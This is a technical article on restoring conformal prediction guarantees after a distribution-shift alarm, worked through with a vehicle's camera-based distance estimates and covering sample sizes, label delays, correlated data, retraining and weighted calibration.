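In one test, a stream of handwritten 3s turned into 7s at image 400, and the 90% confidence set for the changepoint ran from 395 to 400. When each phase contained 20% of the other digit, the set ran from 396 to 407. For wines that switched from white to red at number 400, the researchers ran only the forward test, which rules out candidates that are too early. The earliest remaining candidate was 387, so a winery could release the first 386 bottles as white with 90% confidence. Recalibration requires the latest plausible changepoint, which comes from the backward test.

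### The alarm selects its own evidence

Saha and Ramdas suggest recalibrating on the data after the latest candidate, which with high confidence all come from the new distribution. But if the sample stops at the alarm, it is not a fair sample of that distribution. In an earlier paper, they warn that an ordinary confidence interval computed on the data from the latest candidate to the alarm does not have valid coverage, because the data determine both ends of the sample.

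The observations between a change and the alarm can overstate the new miss rate. Suppose the new miss rate is 25% and a simple monitor raises the alarm at the second miss after the change. The share of misses in each run, counted from the change through the alarm, averages 36% over many runs. Runs with early misses are short and have a high share of misses, and the last observation is always a miss because a miss triggers the alarm.

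A monitor that reacts to large errors therefore tends to leave a sample in which large errors are too common. A threshold computed from that sample is usually too high, which preserves the guarantee but is more conservative than necessary. If the alarm was triggered by unusually small errors, the new threshold is too low. Looking for the changepoint in the same scores can add to the bias, since the search favours a starting point where the scores begin to look different.

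The same problem rules out methods designed for a fixed data set. In *Conformal changepoint localization*, Hore and Ramdas (2026) construct distribution-free confidence sets for a changepoint in such data. After an alarm, though, the number of observations depends on the data, and given that number, the scores on each side of the change are no longer exchangeable.

The engineers can validly use data from before the alarm if they compute an anytime-valid confidence interval for each candidate change time t, using the measurements since t, and take the union of these intervals. Saha and Ramdas prove this for the parameters of a distribution, and the argument should carry over to the 90th percentile of the error, with the largest upper limit as the new threshold. If the set of candidates has a 10% chance of missing the true change time and the intervals add a 5% chance of error, the result holds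 with probability at least 85%, given a genuine alarm. A candidate just before the alarm has almost no measurements after it and will usually make the threshold infinite, so the engineers would have to keep collecting data anyway.

### How much should the operator keep?

Suppose the change came 88 measurements before the alarm, the latest candidate lies 20 measurements after the change, and the vehicle has collected 212 labelled measurements since the alarm.

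Keeping only the data after the alarm leaves 212 scores. If measurements are independent, the events that triggered the alarm do not influence later errors, so these scores are not a selected sample. This policy also works after a false alarm, because the later data then come from the unchanged distribution, which the vehicle still faces. It assumes that the change was abrupt and that no further change follows. It also lengthens the suspension, because calibration starts with no scores.

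Starting from the latest candidate adds 68 scores, about a third more. The engineers then have to correct for selection and accept that the set of candidates may be wrong. The gain would be larger with a slow monitor, but the weak evidence that delays an alarm also widens the set. In the simulation with a mean shift of 1, the alarm came about 13 measurements after the change and the set probably extended about six past the change, so the policy would have added only about seven measurements. The policy seems most useful when labels are expensive, or when the engineers can date the change with a more sensitive score than the one they monitor.

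Vovk and colleagues suggest a related way to choose retraining data, which is to run an evidence process backwards from the most recent data until it detects a loss of exchangeability. This detector also has a delay, so if it needs 50 old scores to detect the change, the window will include those 50 unless the engineers remove them.

The third policy keeps all the data and gives recent measurements more weight. Barber and colleagues analyse weights that shrink by a constant factor with age, for example 0.99 per measurement. If the change came k measurements ago, coverage falls short of its target by at most 0.99^k, which is 41 percentage points at k = 88 and 5 at k = 300. If the measurements are independent, the contamination formula gives a tighter limit, where ε is the old data's share of the weight. This limits the miss rate to at most 17% after 88 new measurements and 10.5% after 300.

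In a simulation where the relation between inputs and answers changed twice in 2,000 steps, coverage averaged 83.5% with equal weights and 88.4% with weights of this kind. It averaged 90.6% when the model was also refitted using the weights. On unchanged data, the weights made the intervals only about 2% wider.

Weighting doesn't need an alarm, so it helps during the delay before one and suits gradual drift, which has no single changepoint. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that it keeps the full guarantee if the data are exchangeable, provided the engineers fix the weights in advance. After an abrupt change, however, the 212 newest scores are enough to set an ordinary 90% threshold, and older data would only contaminate it. A factor of 0.99 also limits the effective sample size to about 200, even if the distribution stays the same for years. For the braking controller, the data after the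 alarm are probably the best default, with a weighted threshold running before it to protect against late alarms.

### If the alarm was false

False alarms may well outnumber real ones. If false alarms occur every 10,000 measurements on average and real changes every 50,000, the vehicle will have about five false alarms for each real change. An operator who discards the calibration set after every alarm will mostly be discarding valid data.

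For a calibration-conditional guarantee of 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the engineers could use the 916th smallest of the original 1,000 errors. With 50 fresh measurements, they have to use the 49th smallest, which gives 96% coverage on average. The controller then allows for larger errors than it needs to, even though the camera has not changed.

Checking the old threshold on fresh data can avoid some of this. The engineers fixed the value of 0.8 metres before the new measurements arrived, so they only have to count how many errors exceed it. If 10 of 100 independent measurements do, they can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 16.4%. This bound is valid whether or not the alarm was false, and it rules out the night route's 25% miss rate. If the controller can tolerate a miss rate of 16.4%, the vehicle can go back to its old threshold without calibrating a new one.

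The check cannot easily restore the original 90%, though. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, a valid 95% test will certify "at most 10%" no more than one time in twenty, however many measurements it uses. To pass reliably, the old threshold needs a true miss rate comfortably below 10%. If the engineers had started with the 951st smallest error, which has a miss rate of about 5%, four misses in 100 measurements would give an upper bound of 8.9%. They should also decide on the number of measurements beforehand or use an anytime-valid test, since otherwise they could stop when the results looked favourable.

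If the old threshold fails the check, the engineers may want to set the new one from the same measurements. Selection then has a similar effect to before. The check failed because many of these errors were large, so the new threshold will tend to be somewhat too high.

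## How much fresh data is needed, and how long is the guarantee suspended?

If the engineers keep only the data recorded after the alarm, the new calibration set starts empty. The length of the suspension then depends on how many measurements the new guarantee requires and how fast usable ones arrive.

### The smallest samples that support a claim

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold at the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among n scores, where α is the miss rate. That rank is at most n only when n ≥ 1/α − 1, so a miss rate of 10% requires at least nine scores. With eight, the required rank is nine, so no score has that rank and the threshold is infinite. With nine, the threshold is the largest score, and the next score has exactly a one in ten chance of exceeding it.

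Nine measurements give only the marginal guarantee. The threshold computed from them has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of missing more than 10% of the time.

Certifying one particular threshold requires more fresh data. Suppose the engineers fix a threshold beforehand and then see n errors, none of them above it. If the true miss rate were α or higher, this would happen with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α), or roughly 3/α. The same minimum applies if the engineers set the threshold at the largest of the n new errors, because its coverage falls below 1 − α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ.

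| Tolerated miss rate α | Finite threshold, valid on average | 95% confidence, no misses | 95% confidence, one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These are best cases, because a threshold with a true miss rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 measurements without a miss. With 200 measurements, the engineers can allow 12 misses, and the same threshold passes about 80% of the time.

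*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* concludes that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a target miss rate of 10%. For a target of 0.1%, 1,000 examples are barely enough to give a finite threshold, and there is a 37% chance that the threshold will lead to more misses than intended.

The minimum also applies separately to each group of inputs that has its own threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* points out that this can turn a large data set into a small one. If the vehicle uses separate thresholds for dark and daylight images, and only a fifth of the images on the night route are daylight, collecting 29 daylight images takes about 145 measurements.

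### What more data buys

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, certify a question-answering service again each time its operator changes a component. With 100 examples and a target miss rate of 10%, they take the 91st smallest score as the threshold. By the Beta law, the miss rate of that threshold exceeds 0.175 with probability 0.0125. So 100 examples aimed at 10% certify only 17.5%. (The error level is lower than the usual 5% because several certificates share one allowance for error.)

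At the same error level, the bound is 0.210 for 50 examples, 0.152 for 200, 0.132 for 500 and 0.122 for 1,000. The excess over 0.10 is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many.

An operator who needs a miss rate of at most 10% has to choose a higher rank. For 95% confidence, the threshold is the 96th smallest of 100 errors or the 188th smallest of 200. These thresholds have average coverage of 95.0% and 93.5%, respectively, compared with 91.5% for the corresponding threshold from 1,000 measurements.

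### From examples to hours

The suspension lasts roughly n/r + d hours, where n is the number of fresh labelled examples needed, r is the number of usable labelled examples per hour, and d is the delay in hours until the last labels arrive.

Suppose a radar measures the true distances immediately and the vehicle encounters one separate obstacle a minute. Alternatively, suppose the radar doesn't work in the new conditions, so staff have to work out the distances from recordings. The vehicle supplies 20 recordings a day, and each result takes three days.

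| Purpose | Examples | Radar | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify 10%, no misses | 29 | 29 minutes | 4.5 days |
| Aim for 10%, certify 17.5% | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 8 days |
| Certify 1%, no misses | 299 | 5 hours | 18 days |
| Match the original calibration set | 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 53 days |
| Certify 0.1%, no misses | 2,995 | 50 hours | 153 days |

The radar times are hours of driving, so a vehicle that drives two hours a day would need more than a week to collect 1,000 measurements. After a snowfall, a fleet could pool its data and finish much sooner, although all the measurements would then come from the same snowfall. Pooling doesn't help with a knocked camera, because it affects only one vehicle.

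Label delays can be much longer elsewhere. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a bank confirms only after a dispute, and loan defaults, which come months after the decision to lend. A forecast for 30 steps ahead can be scored only after those 30 steps have passed, so collecting 100 such scores takes about 130 steps.

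El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, compare this delay with how long past errors remain informative. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained performance well when errors were only autocorrelated, but less well when they switched between regimes. For the vehicle, this comparison can determine whether recalibration is worthwhile. If labels take three days and the snow melts after one, the new bound will describe conditions that have already ended.

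### Labels that arrive selectively

A labeling delay unrelated to the outcome only postpones the guarantee. If misses take longer to label than other cases, the early labels understate the miss rate. Suppose the true miss rate is 25%, staff confirm ordinary measurements after one day, and large errors need a second opinion that takes five days. With 20 measurements a day, the engineers will have about 30 labels after three days, none of them misses. By the table above, this sample would certify a miss rate of 10%.

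A simple safeguard is to define the batch by measurement date and wait for all its labels. If some never arrive, the engineers can count them as misses, which is safe but may widen the bound considerably.

Choosing which examples to label causes a similar problem. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) notes that fresh, independently sampled labels can enlarge a calibration set, but adaptively chosen ones generally do not keep the ordinary guarantee. If staff labeled only the images that look difficult, the threshold would be calibrated to those images. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) offers a method that allows the choice to depend on the input, which gives operators with expensive labels an alternative to random sampling.

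### Correlated measurements

The sample sizes above assume independent measurements. If the radar records the same parked car ten times a second, the vehicle collects 29 measurements in three seconds, but together they provide little more information than one.

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, work out how correlation affects the uncertainty. Score each measurement 1 if the error is within the threshold and 0 if not. With independent measurements, the variance of the threshold's coverage is about α(1 − α)/n. With correlated ones, the covariances of these scores at all time lags, added together, replace α(1 − α). If the correlation shrinks by a factor ρ with each step, the sum is

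α(1 − α)(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.5 the variance is three times as large, so 100 measurements are about as informative as 33 independent ones. At ρ = 0.9 it is 19 times as large. A radar that takes one measurement a second with that correlation collects 3,600 an hour, which are about as informative as 190 independent ones.

These conversions are approximations for large samples, so 190 "effective" measurements don't provide an exact certificate. Correlation can also fade so slowly that the formula fails. In one class of processes that Zhai and colleagues study, halving the uncertainty can take 32 times as much data instead of four.

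Correlation seems to reduce average coverage less. In *Predictive inference for time series* (2025), the loss appears to be proportional to the length of the series' memory divided by n. Correlation therefore mainly threatens the calibration-conditional guarantee.

Another option is to keep only one in every K measurements. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) finds that this improves the bound on the coverage loss while barely changing the width of the intervals. If the vehicle keeps one radar measurement a minute, the correlation between neighbouring measurements drops to about 0.002. The engineers lose some information, but they can treat the remaining 60 measurements an hour as nearly independent.

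### When may the engineers stop collecting?

Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 10%, so a certificate of "below 10%" would be wrong. The engineers test after 29 measurements and pass if there are no misses, which happens with probability 4.7%. If they fail, they continue to 46 measurements and allow one miss in total, which raises the chance of having passed to 7.2%. If they fail again, they continue to 61 and allow two, which raises it to 9.0%. Each test on its own has an error below 5%, but the engineers run up to three tests and stop at the first pass, so their overall error is 9.0%. If they kept testing forever, they would eventually pass with probability 1.

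One remedy is to fix the sample size before drawing the data. Dubey and Huo require this, along with fixing the rank and the error level, and they count abandoned attempts against the total allowance for error. Engineers who want three attempts can give each test a third of the 5% in advance. The smallest sample that suffices when there are no misses then rises from 29 to 39.

The other remedy is an anytime-valid bound, which an evidence process can provide. Here the gambler bets that a fixed threshold has a miss rate below 10%. Each error within the threshold multiplies the capital by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each miss multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the miss rate is 10% or more, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the engineers can stop as soon as it does.

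With no misses, this takes 56 measurements, and each miss adds about 14. If the true miss rate is 5%, the average is about 180. That is slightly fewer than the fixed sample of 200, which fails a fifth of the time, but the waiting time is unpredictable. A threshold with a true miss rate of 9.9% might keep the vehicle waiting almost indefinitely, so the operator also needs a limit after which the engineers give up and change something. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) explicitly allows stopping either when a method is certified or when the budget runs out, with no further correction.

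### Restoring the guarantee in stages

An anytime-valid bound also allows graded restoration, in which the system returns to service early with a loose bound and tightens it as data arrive. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for this. After n measurements, the threshold is the smallest value that at most a share α − γₙ of the errors exceed. For α up to one half, the safety margin is

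γₙ = 1.44 √(α(1 − α)h/n), with h = 2 ln(1 + log₂(n/m)) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

Here δ is the allowed probability of error, and m is the smallest sample that gives a finite threshold. The method divides δ among successive doublings of the sample size, so h keeps growing slowly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence has a miss rate of at most α.

For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is 66. For miss rates of 0.01 and 0.001 it is 718 and 7,237, well over twice the minimum for a single planned test. The formula gives these ranks for the vehicle:

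| Measurements | Rank if the engineers planned only this size | Rank if they may use every size |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29th | none |
| 66 | 64th | 66th |
| 100 | 96th | 100th |
| 200 | 188th | 195th |
| 500 | 462nd | 475th |
| 1,000 | 916th | 936th |

With the radar, the vehicle could therefore rely on a 10% miss rate again after 66 minutes. Its threshold would then be the largest error so far, perhaps three metres, and it might have to drive at walking pace. After 1,000 measurements, the threshold can be low enough for 64 errors to exceed it, so the vehicle can drive faster. Hultberg and colleagues also prove that no margin that holds at every sample size can shrink faster, so a better proof could reduce the constants but not the rate.

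The method assumes that the model stays the same and that all measurements are independent draws from one distribution. Graded restoration can itself violate the second assumption, because the vehicle speeds up as the bound tightens and then encounters different images. Unless the measurements are collected in shadow mode while a person drives normally, the engineers would probably have to certify each speed range separately, with at least the minimum sample for each.

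Hultberg and colleagues also keep the smallest threshold so far, so the threshold can only move down. This is valid if the distribution stays constant. But if conditions get worse again during the restoration, the rule keeps a threshold from the better period, so the monitor has to keep running throughout.

### Recalibrating or retraining?

So far only the network's threshold has changed. Recalibration gives a valid bound even for a poor model, but the bound may be too wide to use. After the camera tilt, for example, the network would still misjudge distances, and the controller would have to allow for these errors on every journey.

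Retraining can make the errors smaller, but it also changes the network's scores, and the old threshold isn't calibrated for them. The engineers have to compute scores on data that the new network was not trained on. A flexible network can reproduce its training answers almost perfectly, so a threshold from those examples might be close to zero. The calibration examples don't have to be newer than the training examples. The engineers can set aside 100 random post-change measurements before training, then compute the new network's scores on those.

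Dubey and Huo measured the effect of skipping recalibration after replacing a deployed model with a weaker one. They aimed for a miss rate of at most 10%. The new model missed 9.9% of the time on average with 100 fresh calibration examples, but 16.4% of the time with a threshold from the old model's scores.

Examples used for training cannot also be used for calibration. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the trade-off, in which more training data make the model more accurate and more calibration data make the coverage more accurate. With 129 post-change measurements, the engineers could use 100 for training and 29 for calibration, but 100 examples are unlikely to be enough to retrain a vision network well.

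A smaller repair may be better. For the tilted camera, correcting for the angle takes one parameter, and in the licence-plate experiment this removed the added error. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, take a similar approach for models that sort inputs into classes. They keep the old model and use some of the new labels to train a small "audit" model, which predicts whether the old one is right on a given input. They then calibrate the combination on the remaining labels. The average guarantee holds however bad the audit model is. In their experiments the method also improved coverage on the harder inputs, though its basic version doesn't guarantee this.

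### CALIPER: how much data does retraining need?

The table of minimum samples doesn't show how much data retraining needs, because that depends on the model and the data. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a test called CALIPER that estimates the amount from the data stream, without any retraining. Retraining too early fits the model to noise, and waiting too long leaves the outdated model in use.

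CALIPER assumes that the stream comes from a dynamical system, in which the present state largely determines the next one, so similar states should have similar successors. With enough data, the best way to predict what follows a given state is to look at the most similar earlier states. If there is too little data, no earlier state is similar enough, and a cruder average over all the data may predict better.

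The test starts after an alarm and repeats these steps for each new observation:

1. It rescales the observations since the alarm and pairs each one with its successor. The newest pair serves as the test case.
2. It gives every earlier observation the weight exp(−θr), where r is its distance from the test case relative to the average distance. A larger θ concentrates the weight on close neighbours.
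3. It computes the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², at the largest θ. If this is below 3(d + 1), where d is the number of variables, it waits for more data.
4. For θ = 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, it fits a weighted linear regression, predicts the newest observation and adds the error to a running total for that θ.
5. If the totals never rise as θ increases, it signals that retraining can begin.

Fujiwara and colleagues prove that, for noisy but reasonably smooth dynamics, data that clearly pass the test have more of this regularity than data that clearly fail. The link from regularity to successful retraining rests on a heuristic argument.

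CALIPER was tested on forecasts of human motion, a simulated chemical plant, vehicle sensors and simulated chaotic systems. The tests used three main types of model and two drift detectors, and compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 observations. For a small neural network on the motion data, with one of the detectors, the mean squared error was 7.1 with CALIPER, 9.9 with 128 observations, 23.9 with 512 and 11.0 with 2,048. For the same network on the chemical plant data, 512 was the best fixed size, although it was the worst on the motion data.

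Across the 24 combinations of data set, main model type and detector, CALIPER had a lower average squared error than the best fixed size in 12, tied in two and did worse in ten. These results are more mixed than Fujiwara and colleagues' claim that it consistently matches or exceeds the best fixed size. For a Transformer on the chaotic systems, for example, CALIPER's error was 0.549, compared with 0.474 for a fixed size of 512. But an operator doesn't know the best fixed size in advance, and CALIPER's losses were small compared with the extra error from choosing a bad one. CALIPER also usually did better than updating the model a little after each observation, which gave the small network an error of 413 on the motion data.

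The method has two difficulties for the vehicle. An image has far too many variables for the distance calculation, so the engineers would first need a compact representation, as Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge. The test also uses no labels. That suits forecasting, where the next observation serves as the label, but a camera stream can be highly regular even when the vehicle has hardly any measured distances to train on.

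Even when CALIPER works well, its signal indicates only that there is enough data for retraining. It does not quantify the retrained model's errors, so calibration still has to follow. The signal also comes when the data happen to look regular, so the observations up to that point are a selected sample. Calibrating on measurements taken after the signal avoids this problem. If training took 512 measurements and calibration another 100, at one a minute, the guarantee would be suspended for a little over ten hours of driving. The engineers may be able to collect the training data faster by using correlated video frames, but the 100 calibration measurements still need to come from separate occasions.

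## When can old calibration data be reweighted instead of replaced?

Getting fresh labels is usually the slowest part of a recalibration, but unlabeled inputs are plentiful because the vehicle records new images from the first second after the alarm. The engineers also still have the 1,000 old errors. After a covariate shift, only the proportions of these errors are wrong, so the engineers can reweight them using the new images.

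Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction, which reweights old calibration data. It weights each old score by the likelihood ratio w(x) of its input, which is the input's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. These weights depend on the input itself, unlike weights that shrink as a measurement ages.

### From ratios to a threshold

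Suppose city driving falls from 90% to 50% of the images and motorway driving rises from 10% to 50%, while nothing changes within either type of road. The engineers then take four steps:

1. They give each old score the weight w(x) of its image. A city image gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and a motorway image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. With 900 city images and 100 motorway images, each group has a total weight of 500.
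2. They add the weight of the new image and place it at infinity, because its error is unknown and could be arbitrarily large.
3. They divide every weight by the total. For a new motorway image the total is 1,005, so each old motorway score counts for 0.5%, each old city score for 0.055%, and infinity for 0.5%.
4. They take as the threshold the smallest score at which the scores up to and including it carry at least 1 − α of the weight.

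If all weights are equal, this gives the ordinary threshold.

Suppose 7% of city errors and 37% of motorway errors exceed the old threshold of 0.8 metres, so the change raises the overall miss rate from 10% to 22%. Suppose also that one old motorway error is 1.4 metres, and that 18 city errors and 17 motorway errors are larger. The larger city errors have a total weight of 10 and the larger motorway errors 85. The new motorway image, whose error is treated as infinite, adds 5. The weight above 1.4 metres is therefore 100 out of 1,005, or just under 10%. Including the 1.4-metre error would raise the share to 10.4%, so the new threshold is 1.4 metres.

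The engineers obtain this bound without measuring any new distances. The threshold can also shrink when easier inputs become more common, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. A vehicle on a sunnier route could therefore allow for smaller errors.

Reweighting loses information, because 100 motorway scores now carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 1,000²/2,778 = 360.

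### Where the proof uses covariate shift

Imagine that the engineers see all 1,001 pairs of image and true distance, but don't know which pair is the new one. Without a change, each pair is equally likely to be the new one. After a change, the probability for a given pair (x, y) is proportional to

q(x)·q(y | x) / (p(x)·p(y | x)),

where p stands for probabilities before the change and q for those after it. Under covariate shift, q(y | x) and p(y | x) are equal, so they cancel and only w(x) remains.

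Given the 1,001 pairs, the new score is therefore a random draw from their scores, with the normalised weights as probabilities. It exceeds their weighted 90% quantile with probability at most 10%. The engineers don't know the new score, so they can't compute that quantile directly. They can replace the new score with infinity in the calculation, because this doesn't change whether the actual new score exceeds the quantile. Averaging over all possible sets of pairs gives the theorem that the new score stays within the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α, for any model and any number of old scores.

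The proof assumes covariate shift and also requires the ratios to be known, but only up to a constant factor, which cancels when each ratio is divided by their total.

In the aerofoil experiment, ordinary thresholds covered 82.2% of the shifted data, and weighting by the true ratios raised average coverage to 90.8%. With weighting, coverage varied more across random splits than it did without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues found nearly the same spread when they ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only as many calibration points as the effective sample size.

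### When the new image forces an infinite bound

The weight at infinity is w(x)/(w(x) + Σw), where the sum runs over the old scores. If this weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite. For α = 0.1, that happens when the new image's weight is more than a ninth of the total weight of the old scores.

With 1,000 old scores, the limit is about 111, far above the motorway weight of 5. But if the engineers have only 30 old scores, 27 from the city and three from the motorway, a new motorway image has 5/35 of the weight, or 14%, and its threshold is infinite. Nine scores would be enough if nothing had changed. For a tolerated miss rate of 0.1%, even 1,000 old scores are too few, because a motorway image places 0.5% of the weight at infinity.

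Reweighting is harder still when a rare condition becomes common. Suppose fog rises from 0.1% of images to 20%, and the old data contain one foggy image. That image gets a weight of 200, and so does a new foggy image. The new image's weight is placed at infinity and makes up a sixth of the total, so the vehicle has no finite bound in fog. On clear images the threshold is finite, but it can't be lower than the error on the old foggy image, because that image carries 20% of the weight. The effective sample size is about 25.

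### When the mix of answers changes

Weights can also correct for label shift, a change in how often each answer occurs while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat label shift the same way as covariate shift, except that the likelihood ratio depends on the answer.

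Suppose traffic becomes denser, so obstacles within 20 metres rise from 20% to 50% of all obstacles, but an obstacle at any given distance looks the same as before. Old scores for near obstacles then get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and those for far obstacles get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weight at infinity depends on the new obstacle's distance, which is unknown, so the method tries each possible distance and keeps those whose score is within the threshold for that distance. There are only two thresholds, one for near distances and one for far, so the vehicle can instead use the larger one for every distance.

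The engineers can estimate the new mix without labels if they know how often the network confuses near and far obstacles. Suppose it outputs "near" for 90% of near obstacles and 10% of far ones. Under the old mix, it output "near" 26% of the time. If it now does so 50% of the time, the new share q of near obstacles satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.5, so q is 50%.

This calculation is valid only if the 90% and 10% are unchanged. A tilted camera could also make the network report "near" more often, and the equation would still have a plausible solution. The engineers therefore need a reason to believe that the change is label shift, such as knowing that traffic has become denser.

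### Why other changes have no such remedy

In principle, weights can correct for any change. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the method for a ratio that depends on both the input and the answer. Coverage is exact if the ratio is correct and approximate if it is nearly correct. After a concept shift, though, the engineers would have to know how often each distance now goes with each image. They can't learn this from unlabelled images, and if they had the labels to learn it, they could use those labels to set a new threshold directly.

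Weighting after the camera tilt could give false reassurance. The tilt moves the horizon in the frame, so the weights would favour old images with a similar horizon, perhaps those taken on hills. The distances recorded with those images come from an untilted camera, so the weighted data would look like the new images but still give the wrong errors.

Reweighting cannot account for inputs that never occurred before the change. If the old data contain no snow, they have no snow errors to weight more heavily, and the ratio for a snowy image is infinite. Suppose snow makes up 5% of the new images and the old errors still apply to the rest. A weighted threshold with 90% coverage on the other images guarantees only 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% overall, because the network's error might exceed the threshold on every snowy image. The engineers could restore 90% overall by aiming for 94.7% on the other images.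 If snow makes up more than 10% of the images, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage, and the vehicle needs a fallback for snow.

### Coverage of the threshold actually obtained

The theorem's guarantee is an average over all kinds of input. In the example, the threshold of 1.4 metres misses about 2% of the time in the city and 17% on the motorway. When the groups are known, the engineers can avoid this imbalance by setting a separate threshold for each group, which stays valid whatever the mix. The 100 old motorway scores are enough to set the motorway threshold. This approach doesn't extend to individual images. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a guarantee for every value of a continuous input requires intervals of infinite expected length.

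The theorem's guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. This matters more with weights, because a few heavily weighted scores can move the threshold a long way. Pournaderi and Xiang (*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, 2024) found on four public data sets that weighting made very high and very low coverage more common. They also proved an upper bound on the coverage shortfall, but it contains an unspecified constant, so an operator can't compute it. Even with that constant set to zero, the bound would allow the vehicle's miss rate to exceed the 10% target by 47 percentage points.

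Pournaderi's *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (September 2026) replaces this with a bound with no unknown constant. If the weighted threshold covers too little, it must lie below a fixed quantile of the new scores. The old scores below that quantile must then have unusually large total weight. That total depends on a single sum of independent terms, and a standard inequality limits how far such a sum can deviate from its average.

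To obtain a calibration-conditional guarantee, the engineers aim for a miss rate of α − γ instead of α. Apart from smaller terms, the margin γ is

√(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n), with σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)Λ.

Here δ is the allowed probability of a bad calibration set, and K² is the average likelihood ratio over the new inputs. Λ is the average ratio over the fraction α of new inputs with the largest ratios, multiplied by α. For the vehicle, K² is 2.78, Λ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.43. At 95% confidence and with the smaller terms included, γ is 5.4 percentage points, so the engineers need the weighted 95.4% quantile. If the distribution had not changed, they would need only the 916th smallest of the 1,000 errors.

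The improvement is largest when the ratio is high only on a rare group. In Pournaderi's example, the group makes up 0.05% of the old data and about 1% of the new, and the target miss rate is 5%. The ratio is close to 21 within the group and 0.99 elsewhere. A method that depends on the largest ratio treats the calibration set as if it were about 21 times smaller. But the average ratio over the most affected 5% of new inputs is only 5.2, and this average largely determines the margin.

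### Rejection sampling and importance-weighted testing

Two methods also certify the specific threshold they produce. Rejection sampling keeps each old score with a probability proportional to its ratio. The kept scores are a sample from the new distribution, so the ordinary certificate applies to them. Importance-weighted testing keeps all the scores and weights each miss by its ratio. It then tests thresholds from the largest down and stops at the first one it can't certify.

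Pournaderi compared the methods in simulations of the rare group. The table gives the extra width of the intervals, relative to a weighted threshold with no safety margin, at 95% confidence:

| Calibration examples | Weighted threshold with margin | Rejection sampling | Importance-weighted testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19.2% | 36.8% | 56.6% |
| 5,000 | 10.4% | 18.4% | 27.0% |
| 20,000 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

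The comparison left out the version of importance-weighted testing that its inventors prefer, which uses bets like those of an evidence process.

Capping the ratio can help when there are few examples. A cap of 1 leaves out the rare group's growth, which uses up one percentage point of the 5% allowance but makes nearly all the old scores usable. With suitable caps, rejection sampling gave narrower intervals than the weighted threshold at 2,000 examples (11.8% extra width against 13.5%) but wider ones at 20,000.

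The ranking also changes when the heavily weighted inputs are common. On the vehicle's new route, rejection sampling would keep all 100 motorway scores and about one in nine city scores. From roughly 200 scores, the engineers would take the 188th smallest, a level of 94% instead of 95.4%. Rejection sampling with a cap also gave the narrowest intervals on four real data sets with strong artificial shifts. But rejection sampling is random, so two engineers with the same data can end up with different thresholds.

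### What the effective sample size misses

The figure of 360 for the vehicle is still too optimistic. Pournaderi's *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (November 2026) derives the exact spread of coverage in large samples, which depends on whether heavily weighted inputs also tend to have large errors. In three simulated shifts with the same effective sample size, the variance of coverage at the 90% level, multiplied by n, was 0.246 when the heavily weighted inputs had large errors, 0.114 when they had small ones, and 0.206 when weights and errors were unrelated. The usual formula is correct only in the last case.

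Motorway images have both heavy weights and large errors. If 2% of city errors and 18% of motorway errors exceed the ideal threshold, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.020 for the vehicle's coverage. About 230 ordinary measurements would give the same spread.

For some shifts, the average ratio over the new inputs is infinite. A few of the n old scores then dominate, however large n is, and uncertainty shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. In one of Pournaderi's examples it shrinks as 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much. The usual formulas for a safety margin are invalid for these shifts.

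### Estimating the ratios

Operators rarely know the ratios, so they often estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives input x a probability p(x) of being new, the estimated ratio is p(x)/(1 − p(x)), up to a constant. Ratios estimated this way gave average coverage of 91.0% on the aerofoil data, with both logistic regression and random forests. When there was no shift, weights from logistic regression gave nearly the same results as no weights, which suggests that weighting after a false alarm can do little harm.

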